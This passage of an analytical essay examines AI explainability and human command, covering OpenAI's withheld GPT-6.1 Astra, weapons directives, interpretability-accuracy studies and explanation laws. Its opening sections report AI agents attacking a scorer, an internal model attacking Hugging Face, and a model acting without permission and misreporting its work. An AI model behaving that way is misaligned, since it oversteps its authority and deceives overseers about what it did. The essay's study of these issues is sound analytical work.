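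Their report also did not cover how training had produced this behaviour or how to change it, because OpenAI and METR had agreed to leave those questions out. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a fuller investigation should establish whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would deal with the cause. That could take weeks or months. OpenAI knows that the agents were after the scorer, so it knows to fix the impossible tasks. Knowing which rewards taught the earlier models not to report such tasks would help it train a model that reports them instead of attacking a company.

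### The model that OpenAI did not release

In September OpenAI stopped a model it had not explained. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but in tests it did worse than its predecessor in two respects. It sometimes went ahead without asking permission and used outside tools where that might be unsafe. It also wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done.

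OpenAI didn't need to know why its model behaved deceptively to cancel the release. Test results and a willingness to give up the product were enough, as they had been with thalidomide. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will look for the root of the problem, then train with rewards for the correct behaviour, and that it will build future versions on the same base model. This plan is sensible if the fault lies in the later training. But if some of the fault comes from the base model, new rewards may hide it without removing it, and OpenAI can't tell which is the case without a diagnosis.

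Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the difficulty as a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness". Suppose a user asks an agent to book a train and the website requires an account. An agent that stops to ask at every such point is of little use, but one that never stops will eventually agree to something the user would have refused. No instruction can list all these cases in advance. A user who has only the agent's average score must find out what it does in each case as it happens, whereas one who knew what it treats as permission could predict most of them.

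The tests of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, show how much such scores depend on the test. OpenAI found it better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI shelves Astra 6.1 after safety tests raise red flags*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that it went outside its intended behaviour more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute also found that it carried out simulated cyberattacks at much higher rates. Both results may be correct, because the two organisations put the model in different situations. A company that wants to use the model has to decide which tests are more like its own work, and it is largely guessing unless it has some idea why the model behaves differently in them.

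Command can also increase while the ability to explain decreases, as eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* points out about the same model. If OpenAI's tests are representative, users have more command of the model than before but are less able to explain what it does, because its reasoning is harder to monitor. If they aren't, the weaker monitoring makes that harder to discover.

Withholding a model from the public also does not protect outsiders from harm it causes during development. Many of the known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never meant to release, according to Mint. A decision not to sell the model that attacked Hugging Face would not have protected the company. To protect outsiders, a developer needs to be able to command a model during training and testing, when the developer knows it least.

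### Military command

Officers have always commanded people whose minds they can't read. An officer relies on training, discipline and clear orders, and the law can hold him responsible if he should have known that his troops would commit a crime and did nothing to prevent it. Part of this carries over to machines, but the threat of punishment can't deter a weapon, so the officer has to rely more on his ability to foresee what it will do.

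Wiener had already considered learning machines that would launch nuclear weapons in a war. They could not learn from real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity, so they would have to learn from war games. He warned that if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival.

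The main American rule is Directive 3000.09 of the Department of Defense, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve each shot they fire. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most of the detailed requirements concern the powers of command:

- The weapon must act as its commander intends, within limits of time and area, or else break off or ask the operator.
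- Developers must test it in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts.
- If the system changes, for example because it has learned something, they must test it again.
- Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

The directive comes closer to explanation where it requires controls that trained operators can understand, clear feedback on the system's status, and methods and data that can be audited. It doesn't require an explanation of why the weapon chose a target. The American approach to command thus relies mainly on tests and switches, and on review by senior officials before development and again before use. Some defensive weapons that an operator supervises, such as those that protect a ship against sudden missile attacks, are exempt from that review. Wiener's problem recurs with these weapons, because people would be too slow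 to choose each target.

A human operator is a weak protection when he has little time to decide and doesn't know the reasons for the system's judgment. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet as a hostile missile and shot it down, killing both of its crew. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and a British inquiry noted that such crews learned to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry was able to find out what had gone wrong partly because people had written the criteria for classifying targets and could see that they were too broad. If a network had learned those criteria from data, investigators would have had to work them out by experiment, as Pomerleau did with the grass.

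States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. The principles they adopted in 2019 keep humans responsible for decisions to use these weapons and call for "a responsible chain of human command and control", but they mention neither predictability nor explainability. Later drafts by the chair of the talks use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The talks were meant to prepare elements of a possible agreement for the convention's review conference in November 2026, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had asked for a binding treaty by the end of that year.

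NATO has gone further, at least in its wording. Its 2021 AI strategy includes "explainability and traceability" among its principles, but describes them largely in terms of understandable systems and proper reviews and procedures. This leaves open how much anyone must be able to explain about a single decision.

The International Committee of the Red Cross has made the clearest demand in the UN debate. Since 2021 it has recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects cannot be "sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". This standard applies to a weapon's effects, not its calculations, so a weapon controlled by an unreadable network might meet it if the weapon could fire only at incoming missiles, over open sea, for ten minutes. A weapon with a readable rule, such as to fire at anything warm that moves, could fail the standard if released near a town, because the commander could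 not foresee whom it would kill.

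## What explainability costs in performance

A readable rule can still be a terrible one, like the rule that a weapon should fire at anything warm. Premise 5 (that requiring explanations gives up the gains) assumes more generally that readable rules usually perform worse than unreadable ones. Researchers can test this by giving readable and unreadable models the same task and comparing their scores. The result depends heavily on whether the task is prediction from a table, such as a bank's loan records, or the open-ended work that people give to language models.

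### Breiman's grades and DARPA's sketch

The best-known statement that accuracy and simplicity conflict in prediction comes from the statistician Leo Breiman's 2001 paper on the "two cultures" of statistics. He compared a single decision tree with a random forest, his own method, which grows a hundred or so trees on random samples of the data and combines their votes. A person can follow one tree but not the combined vote of a hundred. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

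His own results show that the loss in accuracy varies by task. In identifying capital letters from 16 measurements of each image, the single tree got 12.4 percent wrong and the forest 3.4 percent. In predicting diabetes from a few medical facts, the tree got 25.3 percent wrong and the forest 24.2 percent. Using the tree instead of the forest therefore meant nine more errors per hundred predictions for the letters, but only about one more for diabetes. A single tree is also a fairly weak example of a readable model, so a better one might have come closer to the forest's accuracy.

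*The Price of Interpretability* (2019) recounts that Breiman gave machine learning two objectives, prediction and information about how the inputs relate to the output. He thought an accurate model was the more reliable source of that information, so people should build it first and examine it afterwards. Post hoc explanation follows the same strategy.

DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. Its presentations included a chart of performance against explainability. It showed deep learning with the highest performance and the least explainability, decision trees with the opposite, and other methods in between. The axes had no units, and the positions were not based on any experiment. The programme aimed to make models more explainable while keeping their performance high, a goal that Emmert-Streib and colleagues quote as a definition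 of explainable AI.

Other researchers have often redrawn this kind of chart. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) calls its version tentative and warns that more complex models are not necessarily more accurate. The chart gives each method a fixed position, but in Breiman's results the gap between the same two methods was nine points on one dataset and one on another.

### A pneumonia model that doctors could read

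In the mid-1990s the computer scientist Rich Caruana worked on a project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate model. It had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard readable method that adds up weighted facts. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing gives 0.5.)

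The team decided not to use the network on patients because another model, which produced readable rules, had learned that asthma *lowers* a pneumonia patient's risk of dying, and the network had presumably learned the same thing from the same records. The pattern was real. Hospitals knew that pneumonia was dangerous for people with asthma and usually sent them straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that relied on the prediction to send them home would have denied them the intensive care that lowered their risk.

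The team could have corrected for asthma, but it had no way to tell what other rules of this kind the network contained. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a generalised additive model, which gives each factor its own curve and adds up the results:

score = baseline + f(age) + g(asthma) + h(blood pressure) + ...

Each letter stands for a curve that the model learns from data. The learning program cycles through the factors many times, slightly adjusting one curve at each step to reduce the remaining errors. A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^−score), then turns the score into a probability.

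Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline is −3.0 and that a patient's age adds 0.9, her low blood pressure adds 0.8 and her asthma subtracts 0.4. Her score is −1.7, which corresponds to a 15 percent risk of dying. Without the asthma term it would be −1.3, or 21 percent. A doctor who sees these terms can tell exactly how much the model lowered the estimate because of the asthma, and can object to that adjustment.

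Separate curves can't represent an effect that depends on a combination of factors. At the hypothetical bank described earlier, an applicant lost 10 points if her income was low *and* her debts were high, and one curve for income plus another for debts can't produce that penalty. Caruana's model therefore also included some terms that cover two factors together, which people can view as coloured maps.

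The pneumonia model had 56 terms, and a doctor could inspect each one. Predicted risk stayed low and level for young patients and climbed after about age 67. It then jumped at 86 and fell again after 100, which makes little biological sense but might reflect how hard doctors try to save patients of different ages. The graph for asthma showed the false rule at once, and an expert could correct it by setting that term to zero.

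Caruana and colleagues tested the model on two tasks: predicting deaths from pneumonia and predicting which patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Readable? | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
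| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

Boosted trees are a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. They beat the additive model with pairs by 0.0002 on the second task and lost to it on the first. In the 1990s, choosing logistic regression over the network had meant giving up 0.09. More accurate readable models have since closed most of that gap, although the 1990s figures come from a different version of the data.

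Calling the model readable is an overstatement for the second task, in which it used almost 4,000 facts about each patient. Although a doctor can look at any one of those curves, no doctor will look at all of them.

The asthma rule also raises a problem with measuring the performance lost by choosing a readable model. Asthma patients in the test records did die less often, so a model that keeps the false rule scores better on those records than one that a doctor has corrected. Part of an opaque model's apparent accuracy may come from rules like this, which would do harm if a hospital acted on them. If so, comparing scores on old records overstates that loss.

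### Rudin's argument from the number of good models

Breiman also noticed in 2001 that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. An analyst picking five of 30 facts has 142,506 possible choices, and quite a few may come within one percent of the best. Breiman regarded this as a difficulty because the models lead to different conclusions about which facts matter.

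Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in a 2019 paper that if a dataset allows a large and varied set of nearly equally accurate models, the set probably contains a simple one. She concluded that people making high-stakes decisions should look for that model instead of explaining an opaque one afterwards.

Chance is one reason such sets can be large. Two loan applicants may have identical files, yet one repays and the other loses her job and defaults. No model can predict both outcomes correctly from those files. If such luck decides 20 loans in every 100, even the best possible model is right only 80 percent of the time, and much of the fine detail in the records is noise. A complicated model can memorise that detail, but doing so won't help it predict whether the next applicant will repay.

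It can also be hard to tell whether one model is better than another. Suppose a network gets 7,550 of 10,000 test loans right and a short list of rules gets 7,500. If the two disagree about 1,000 loans, the network is right on 525 of those and the rules on 475. Tossing a coin for each disagreement would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine.

In Rudin's best-known example, she and her colleagues found three rules that predicted new arrests in data from Florida about as well as COMPAS, a secret risk score used by American courts. The rules predict an arrest if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. Anyone can see that the first rule treats men and women differently and ask whether it should. Her team also entered a 2018 contest to explain opaque models of credit risk, but submitted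 a readable model instead. The team reported that this model was about as accurate as the opaque ones it had tried.

The argument applies only when each fact means something by itself, as income does but a single pixel doesn't, and when the user accepts "nearly as accurate" as good enough. Half a percentage point of accuracy may be worth a lot of money to a large bank. Even if a simple model exists, it may be hard to find. Searching for the best small decision tree can take far more computing than training an ordinary one, and an analyst may need weeks to define suitable facts.

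Nobody can list all the good models for a real dataset, but Rudin, Lesia Semenova and Ronald Parr proposed an indirect way to judge how many there are. If very different methods score about the same, the set of good models is probably large. The pneumonia comparison fits this pattern, since all five methods score within 0.015 of each other. On Breiman's letters dataset, the forest scored far better than the tree, which suggests that a simple model might not be accurate enough.

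*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey from Rudin's group, calls it "absolutely magical" that simple yet accurate models exist for so many real datasets. This pattern comes from the datasets people have tried, and it might not hold for the next one.

### Better opaque models for tables

The broadest direct test of premise 5 on tabular data supports Rudin. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used methods on 20 datasets. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. Users therefore don't always have to give up one for the other, though an opaque model can still be better on a particular dataset.

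Readable models can also take a long time to train. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 real datasets. The best methods for predicting a number were usually the explainable boosting machine, a descendant of Caruana's model, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula as Eureqa did. No method was reliably ahead at choosing between two categories, and a dataset's properties did little to predict which would do best. Methods that force a model to be small took much longer to train, which Billa and colleagues call an "interpretability tax". The study included no opaque models, so its results help a bank choose among readable methods but don't show how much performance it gives up by using one.

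Opaque models have meanwhile improved. In January 2025 Noah Hollmann and colleagues published TabPFN, a neural network trained on many millions of artificial tables, in *Nature*. A bank gives it the old loan records together with a new application, and the network predicts the outcome in a single pass, without further training. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest earlier methods that had been tuned for four hours. It is also opaque in a new way, because the network derives the bank's lending rule from the records each time instead of storing it as a separate set of weights that someone could study.

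TabPFN's lead was less clear on a wider range of tables. *TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark, uses 51 datasets, some of them much larger than TabPFN was built for. In its June 2025 results, this version of TabPFN came first on 11 datasets, but its overall rating was 1,414, compared with 1,532 for a well-tuned form of boosted trees. The explainable boosting machine also finished below the tuned boosted trees.

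Prediction methods can be compared using Elo ratings, like those of chess players. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a random forest with standard settings is rated 1,000, and a 400-point lead means that a method should win 91 percent of comparisons. By September 2026, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by TabPFN's own developer, rated the newest version at 1,866 and its predecessor at 1,631. A method rated 1,866 should beat the random forest, which Breiman graded A+ for prediction, in more than 99 percent of comparisons.

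An Elo rating measures how often a method wins but not by how much. TabArena therefore also reports improvability, the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than a given method's, averaged over the datasets. If a method has an error of 10 and the best has 9.3, its improvability is 7 percent. TabPFN-3.5 has an improvability of 7 percent and its predecessor 11 percent, so the newer version's error is roughly 4 percent lower. Yet its lead of 235 Elo points means it should win about four in five comparisons with the older version. A bank that read only the ratings would overestimate how much performance it would lose by using an older or simpler model.

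The ranking was still changing in November. *TabAbax* (2026) put TabPFN-3.5 at 1,859 in a comparison of 99 methods, with a wide margin of error. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), another developer's report on its own model, claims first place on eight benchmarks. Six of them use Elo ratings, and on all six the model's margin of error overlaps with that of its closest rival from outside NVIDIA.

The most useful recent figure comes from *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026), which uses TabICLv2, one of the new opaque networks, to build a readable rule for each case. The method first fits a weighted sum to the network's predictions for the whole dataset. For each new case, it then uses the network to find the most similar earlier cases and fits a second weighted sum to the first sum's errors on those cases. The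 two sums together make the prediction.

Over 386 evaluations, the method scored 1.1 percentage points lower than TabICLv2 alone. A bank that lost that much accuracy would make about 1,100 more mistakes per 100,000 applications. But the method beat CatBoost, a leading form of boosted trees, in 266 evaluations, so the readable rule did better than many of the opaque models that banks already use.

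However, this rule is only partly readable. Suppose the shared sum counts one point for every thousand of income, and the correction reduces that to 0.6 for one applicant. She can see the 0.6, and it did determine her score. But the reduction comes from a few hundred earlier borrowers whom the network matched to her as similar, and nobody can tell her why it matched her to those borrowers. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also tested their own method, so other researchers still need to confirm the 1.1-point figure.

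Emmert-Streib and colleagues suggest that nobody should choose an opaque model by default. They recommend trying a readable alternative on the same data and comparing the number of errors each model makes, along with the risks and benefits of each kind of error. When the data is a table, an analyst can often do this in an afternoon, and the result is better evidence about that bank's loans than any average over 51 datasets.

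### Answers that a weaker reader can check

No such comparison is possible for language models, because nobody has built a readable model that can do what they do. The same is largely true for models of photographs and sound, whose inputs are many numbers that mean little individually. Researchers have instead measured how much performance language models lose when they are made open in more limited ways.

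One form of explainability is an answer that a reader can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, an OpenAI study, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on grade-school maths problems. When they rewarded it only for correct answers, its solutions became accurate but hard to follow. It began to solve each problem in several ways in one text, and late in training most of the text was unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge a solution were slower and made more mistakes than with the untrained model's solutions.

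The researchers then trained the model together with a much smaller one, the verifier. They told the large model to play either a helpful or a sneaky role. They rewarded it in the helpful role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that did. After each round, they trained a new verifier on data that included the latest solutions from both roles, so that it learned to recognize the misleading ones.

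Over several rounds, the sneaky solutions took longer to find and their flaws became subtler, while the helpful solutions became more accurate and easier for people to judge. By the end, people could judge the helpful solutions as well as they had judged the untrained model's. The model was much more accurate than before training, but less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax".

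The trade-off between performance and readability depended on the verifier's size. A verifier with a thousandth of the large model's computing power worked well. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and gave poor results, while a verifier as large as the model led to accurate solutions that were hard to read. The method may therefore not work on models far more capable than any reader, because the gap between writer and reader could be too wide.

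A legible solution also justifies an answer rather than faithfully explaining how the model reached it, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's schoolbook account of how it added 36 and 59. Kirchner and colleagues point out that this offers a way to reduce the legibility tax, because a model could reason in whatever way works best and then write a separate solution for the reader. For a maths problem, that might give people everything they need and require only some extra text. But a refused loan applicant would get a persuasive case for the refusal that might have nothing to do with its cause.

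### Smaller models that reason for longer

Making a model easier to monitor can require more computing rather than a loss of capability. In OpenAI's December 2025 study of monitorability, Guan and colleagues found that developers can often replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, is about equally capable, and is easier to monitor. The smaller model generally needs more computing in total to reach the same capability, and OpenAI calls this extra computing a "monitorability tax".

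The reason is probably that a smaller network usually does fewer steps in each pass, so it has to write more of them down.

The size of the tax depends on how much longer the smaller model has to reason. Suppose that the large model uses 100 units of computing per word and needs 500 words, which comes to 50,000 units. A model a quarter of its size uses 25 units per word. If it needs 2,000 words, the bill is the same and monitoring is free. If it needs 4,000, the bill doubles. The user also has to wait for eight times as many words, though the smaller model produces each one faster. (These numbers are invented.)

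For a bank that uses a language model to read loan files, doubling the computing might add a few cents to each application. A company that runs millions of agents would notice the added cost. But the smaller model can't do some tasks however much computing it uses to reason, and those tasks require the large model.

That limit has become more important since GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI found harder to monitor than its predecessor. A user who chooses the older model for this reason gives up whatever only the newer one can do. If Fortune is right about Astra's looped design, choosing a more monitorable model would mean losing the benefit of looping. No one has published a figure for the size of that benefit.

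### A network made mostly of zeros

Training a language model whose internal workings people can understand is the option that sacrifices the most performance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, another OpenAI study, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on computer code and forced nearly all their weights to be zero. In the most extreme models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each unit then has only a few connections, so the model is less able to spread one concept over many units.

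For 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the model that could do the task on its own. These parts, called circuits, were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this has nine connections. One unit detects the opening quotation mark, another registers which kind it is, and a later part of the network copies that information to the end of the text.

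Understanding a circuit also let the researchers predict mistakes. Programmers write lists in square brackets, and a list inside another list needs two closing brackets. The model determines how many to write by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it writes two if the average is above 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets among ten symbols has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly writes two. If the list grows to 40 symbols, the average falls to 0.05 and the model writes only one. The researchers confirmed that long lists cause this mistake, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

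Sparse models, in which most of the weights are zero, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of comparable ability, both to train and to use. If an ordinary model takes a month to train, an equally capable sparse one would take between 8 and 83 years on the same machines. This is partly because AI chips are built to multiply full blocks of numbers and save little time when the zeros are scattered. Gao and colleagues expect better methods to reduce the extra computing, but they doubt that sparse models will ever be as efficient as ordinary ones or match the leading systems. They think it may be possible to build sparse models about as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

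Even with this trade-off, interpreting the model takes work. The researchers spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, and they chose tasks that looked simple. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights. More capable models might do difficult things in ways that have no simple description, in which case setting more weights to zero would not help.

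*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), a follow-up, reports that many of the remaining weights each have a meaning that people can state, far more than in ordinary models. A developer therefore gets more explainability for the same loss of performance. The paper does not show how much performance would be lost at larger scale, because the tests again used small models. The ordinary pretrained model in the comparison, Pythia-70m, has about 70 million weights.

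Gao and colleagues also tried a less demanding method, training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one and learning to translate between the two. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened the text and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. They suggest using this method on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception, so that a developer would need to interpret only that part of a leading model. These results are preliminary, and nobody has shown that the method works on models that large.

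### Where the price is small, large or unknown

For many tables of meaningful facts, a readable model performs almost as well as an opaque one. The newest opaque models may widen the gap to about a percentage point, if the result of Eisenberg and colleagues also applies to fully readable models, which it might not. Premise 5 is therefore false for much of the routine scoring that banks, courts and hospitals do. It is also false for any requirement that a counterfactual explanation can satisfy, since the bank can meet that requirement without replacing its network.

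Readable models that work directly on photographs, sound or language perform so much worse than opaque ones that most users would regard them as a different and worse product. The loss is smaller when people settle for answers they can check or reasoning they can monitor. It takes the form of lower accuracy or extra computing, and on some tasks the extra computing might be negligible.

Nobody can yet faithfully explain the most capable systems, however much performance they give up, so the size of the sacrifice required is unknown. The 100- to 1,000-fold penalty measured on small models may shrink with better engineering or grow with model size. OpenAI found that models that predict text better also reason better without writing the reasoning down, which suggests that monitorability could also come to require a larger sacrifice. Premise 5 is most plausible for the most capable systems, but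 the evidence for it there is extrapolated from small models and school arithmetic.

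## Laws that require explanations for particular uses

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before anyone could measure how much accuracy is lost by requiring explanations. An explainability requirement like this one lets people use a system for a given purpose only if they can explain its outputs. Current rules cover particular uses, such as lending, public benefits and medical advice. They differ in what counts as an explanation, and even more in what happens when nobody can give one.

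### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex or age. Under section 701(d), as the Federal Reserve Board (2011) restated it, a lender that rejects an applicant must either give her the reasons or tell her that she has a right to them. The lender has 30 days to do so, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. This helps enforce the ban on discrimination, because the applicant can compare the stated reason with how the lender treated other people.

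Regulation B, issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires the reasons to be specific and to be the principal ones. A lender can't just write that the applicant's score was too low or that she didn't meet its internal standards.

The CFPB's official interpretation of the regulation requires a faithful explanation but allows a very short one. It says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough. But the lender must name the factors that actually lowered her score. If the age of her car was a principal reason, the notice must include it, even if she can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

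Many lenders use a points system, and the interpretation lets them choose how to find the principal reasons. They may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Here is an invented case in which the choice matters:

| Factor | This applicant | People who just passed | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
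| Payment history | 10 | 16 | 22 |
| Income | 12 | 15 | 18 |
| Time at current address | 4 | 12 | 11 |

Compared with applicants who barely passed, the applicant falls furthest short on time at her address, by 8 points. Compared with all applicants, she falls furthest short on payment history, by 12 points. The lender may lawfully list either factor first in the notice. Shapley values depend on the choice of baseline in the same way, so this problem is older than machine learning.

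A neural network doesn't assign separate points to each factor, so the lender needs a post hoc method to find the principal reasons for its decision. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that common attribution methods can't reliably show whether more income would raise a score, but Regulation B doesn't require the notice to include that.

CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (May 2022) says that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. In a footnote, the bureau acknowledges that some lenders use post hoc explanation methods but warns that these only approximate the model. The lender must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. In *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022), the law firm Cooley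 told its clients that using a model too complex for the lender to say why it refused someone may itself break the law.

The CFPB withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. According to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau's reasons were that guidance that goes beyond the statutes is unlawful, and that even lawful guidance should return only if it is needed to reduce the burden of compliance.

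The withdrawal removed the bureau's opinion about complex algorithms but left the Act and Regulation B in place. The regulation still includes the sample refusal notices, according to CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, a copy last checked against the official text on 24 August 2026. Neither the Act nor the regulation makes an exception for models that are hard to understand, and applicants can sue for damages without the bureau's help. A lender would be unwise to treat the withdrawal as permission to stop giving real reasons, although the bureau may now be less likely to pursue a lender that does.

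### A French bar on algorithms that revise their own rules

The rule that deals most directly with autonomous learning comes from France's Constitutional Council, which can review a law before it takes effect. In 2018 Parliament passed a data protection law that let government agencies decide individual cases, such as benefit claims, by algorithm alone. A group of senators asked the Council to strike that provision down. Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) records their objections and the Council's reply.

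The senators worried mainly about "self-learning" algorithms, which can revise the rules they apply. They argued that an agency using one can't know which rules produced its decision, so it can't guarantee that those rules are lawful. The French constitution gives the power to make regulations mainly to the prime minister, and the senators thought an algorithm that writes its own rules would exercise that power in his place. French law also requires regulations to be published beforehand, which would be impossible because nobody could determine the algorithm's rules in advance.

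This is close to the opacity argument in constitutional terms. If people can't read what the best systems learn (premise 2) and can't command what they can't explain (premise 4), then an agency using such a system would be governing by rules it neither chose nor knew.

The Council upheld the provision, but only after reading it narrowly. An algorithm may assess a person's situation only by rules and criteria that the controller (the body responsible for the system) has defined in advance, and the agency can't apply any rules other than the law in force. On that reading, the agency hasn't handed over any power, because the algorithm only applies rules that are already set.

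The Council then listed three conditions for a decision based on an algorithm alone:

- The decision must state that an algorithm produced it, and the agency must describe the algorithm's main characteristics to the person if she asks.
- She must be able to appeal to the agency, which can't rely on the algorithm alone when it answers her. If she goes on to court, the judge can demand the algorithm's characteristics too.
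- The algorithm must not use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, political opinions or health.

The Council held that the duty to describe an algorithm bars an agency from using it as the sole basis of any individual decision if disclosing how it works would reveal a protected secret. A secret commercial score like COMPAS would fail this test even if its formula were simple.

Finally, the controller must have mastery (*maîtrise*) of the algorithm and how it changes, so that it can explain to the person, in detail and in a form she can understand, how the system handled her case. The Council concluded that an agency can't base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the controller's supervision and approval ("sans le contrôle et la validation").

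Suppose a housing office uses a model that retrains itself every night on that day's cases. On Monday it grants benefit to people who share a flat with a relative, but by Friday it refuses them. No official chose the change, so nobody can tell an applicant refused on Friday which rule she failed to meet. The bar would not apply if the model only proposed the new version and an official examined and approved it before the office used it.

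*Maîtrise* is close in meaning to command in premise 4. But premise 4 makes explanation a condition of command, whereas the Council holds that an agency needs command of its system in order to give the citizen the explanation it owes her. Even if an agency kept full command of an unreadable network, by testing it and being ready to switch it off, it would still owe the citizen an explanation of her case.

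The ban covers only systems that change their rules without approval. Most machine-learning models in use learn from old records and then decide cases with fixed weights until somebody installs a new version, so an agency that tests and approves each version complies with the ban. But the agency must still explain the result in detail, which may rule out a large neural network anyway. It's also debatable whether an agency has "defined in advance" the criteria of a network whose weights no official can read, and the Council didn't address that question.

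It also didn't specify what approval requires. An official might study the changed rules, or might sign after looking at one accuracy figure. Only an official who had studied the rules could tell Friday's applicant why she lost her benefit.

An agency can also avoid the bar by involving a person in each decision, because the Council limited only decisions based *solely* on an algorithm. *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (Conseil constitutionnel, 2020) discusses a related case that the students' union UNEF brought about the algorithms universities use to sort applications. The Council allowed universities to keep the details of those algorithms from third parties, partly because a committee must still assess the applicants. But it required each university, once admissions were over, to publish the criteria it had used and say how far it had used an algorithm. A committee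 with thousands of files and little time may just accept the algorithm's results, like the loan officer who learned to approve whatever his network recommended.

The 2018 ruling still stands. The Conseil constitutionnel (2023) listed it among its case law on algorithms in the file for a decision on video surveillance, and French data protection law still contains the duty of mastery.

### What an intelligible explanation is in the European Union

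The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes an important automated decision about them. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, until the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) settled the question in February 2025.

In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a contract for 10 euros a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the assessment had worked, she learned only that certain social and demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". The score that Dun & Bradstreet showed her suggested very good credit, although the actual assessment had led to the refusal.

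An Austrian court appointed an expert to decide what Dun & Bradstreet should disclose. He wanted CK to get the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data counted the same. To let her check this information, he also wanted a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU instead held that CK has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the system used and how, so that she can contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from explaining.

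The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful. The account CK received was plausible, but it couldn't explain why she was refused with such a good score. The judges said that if the actual assessment differed from the one she was shown, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain the difference.

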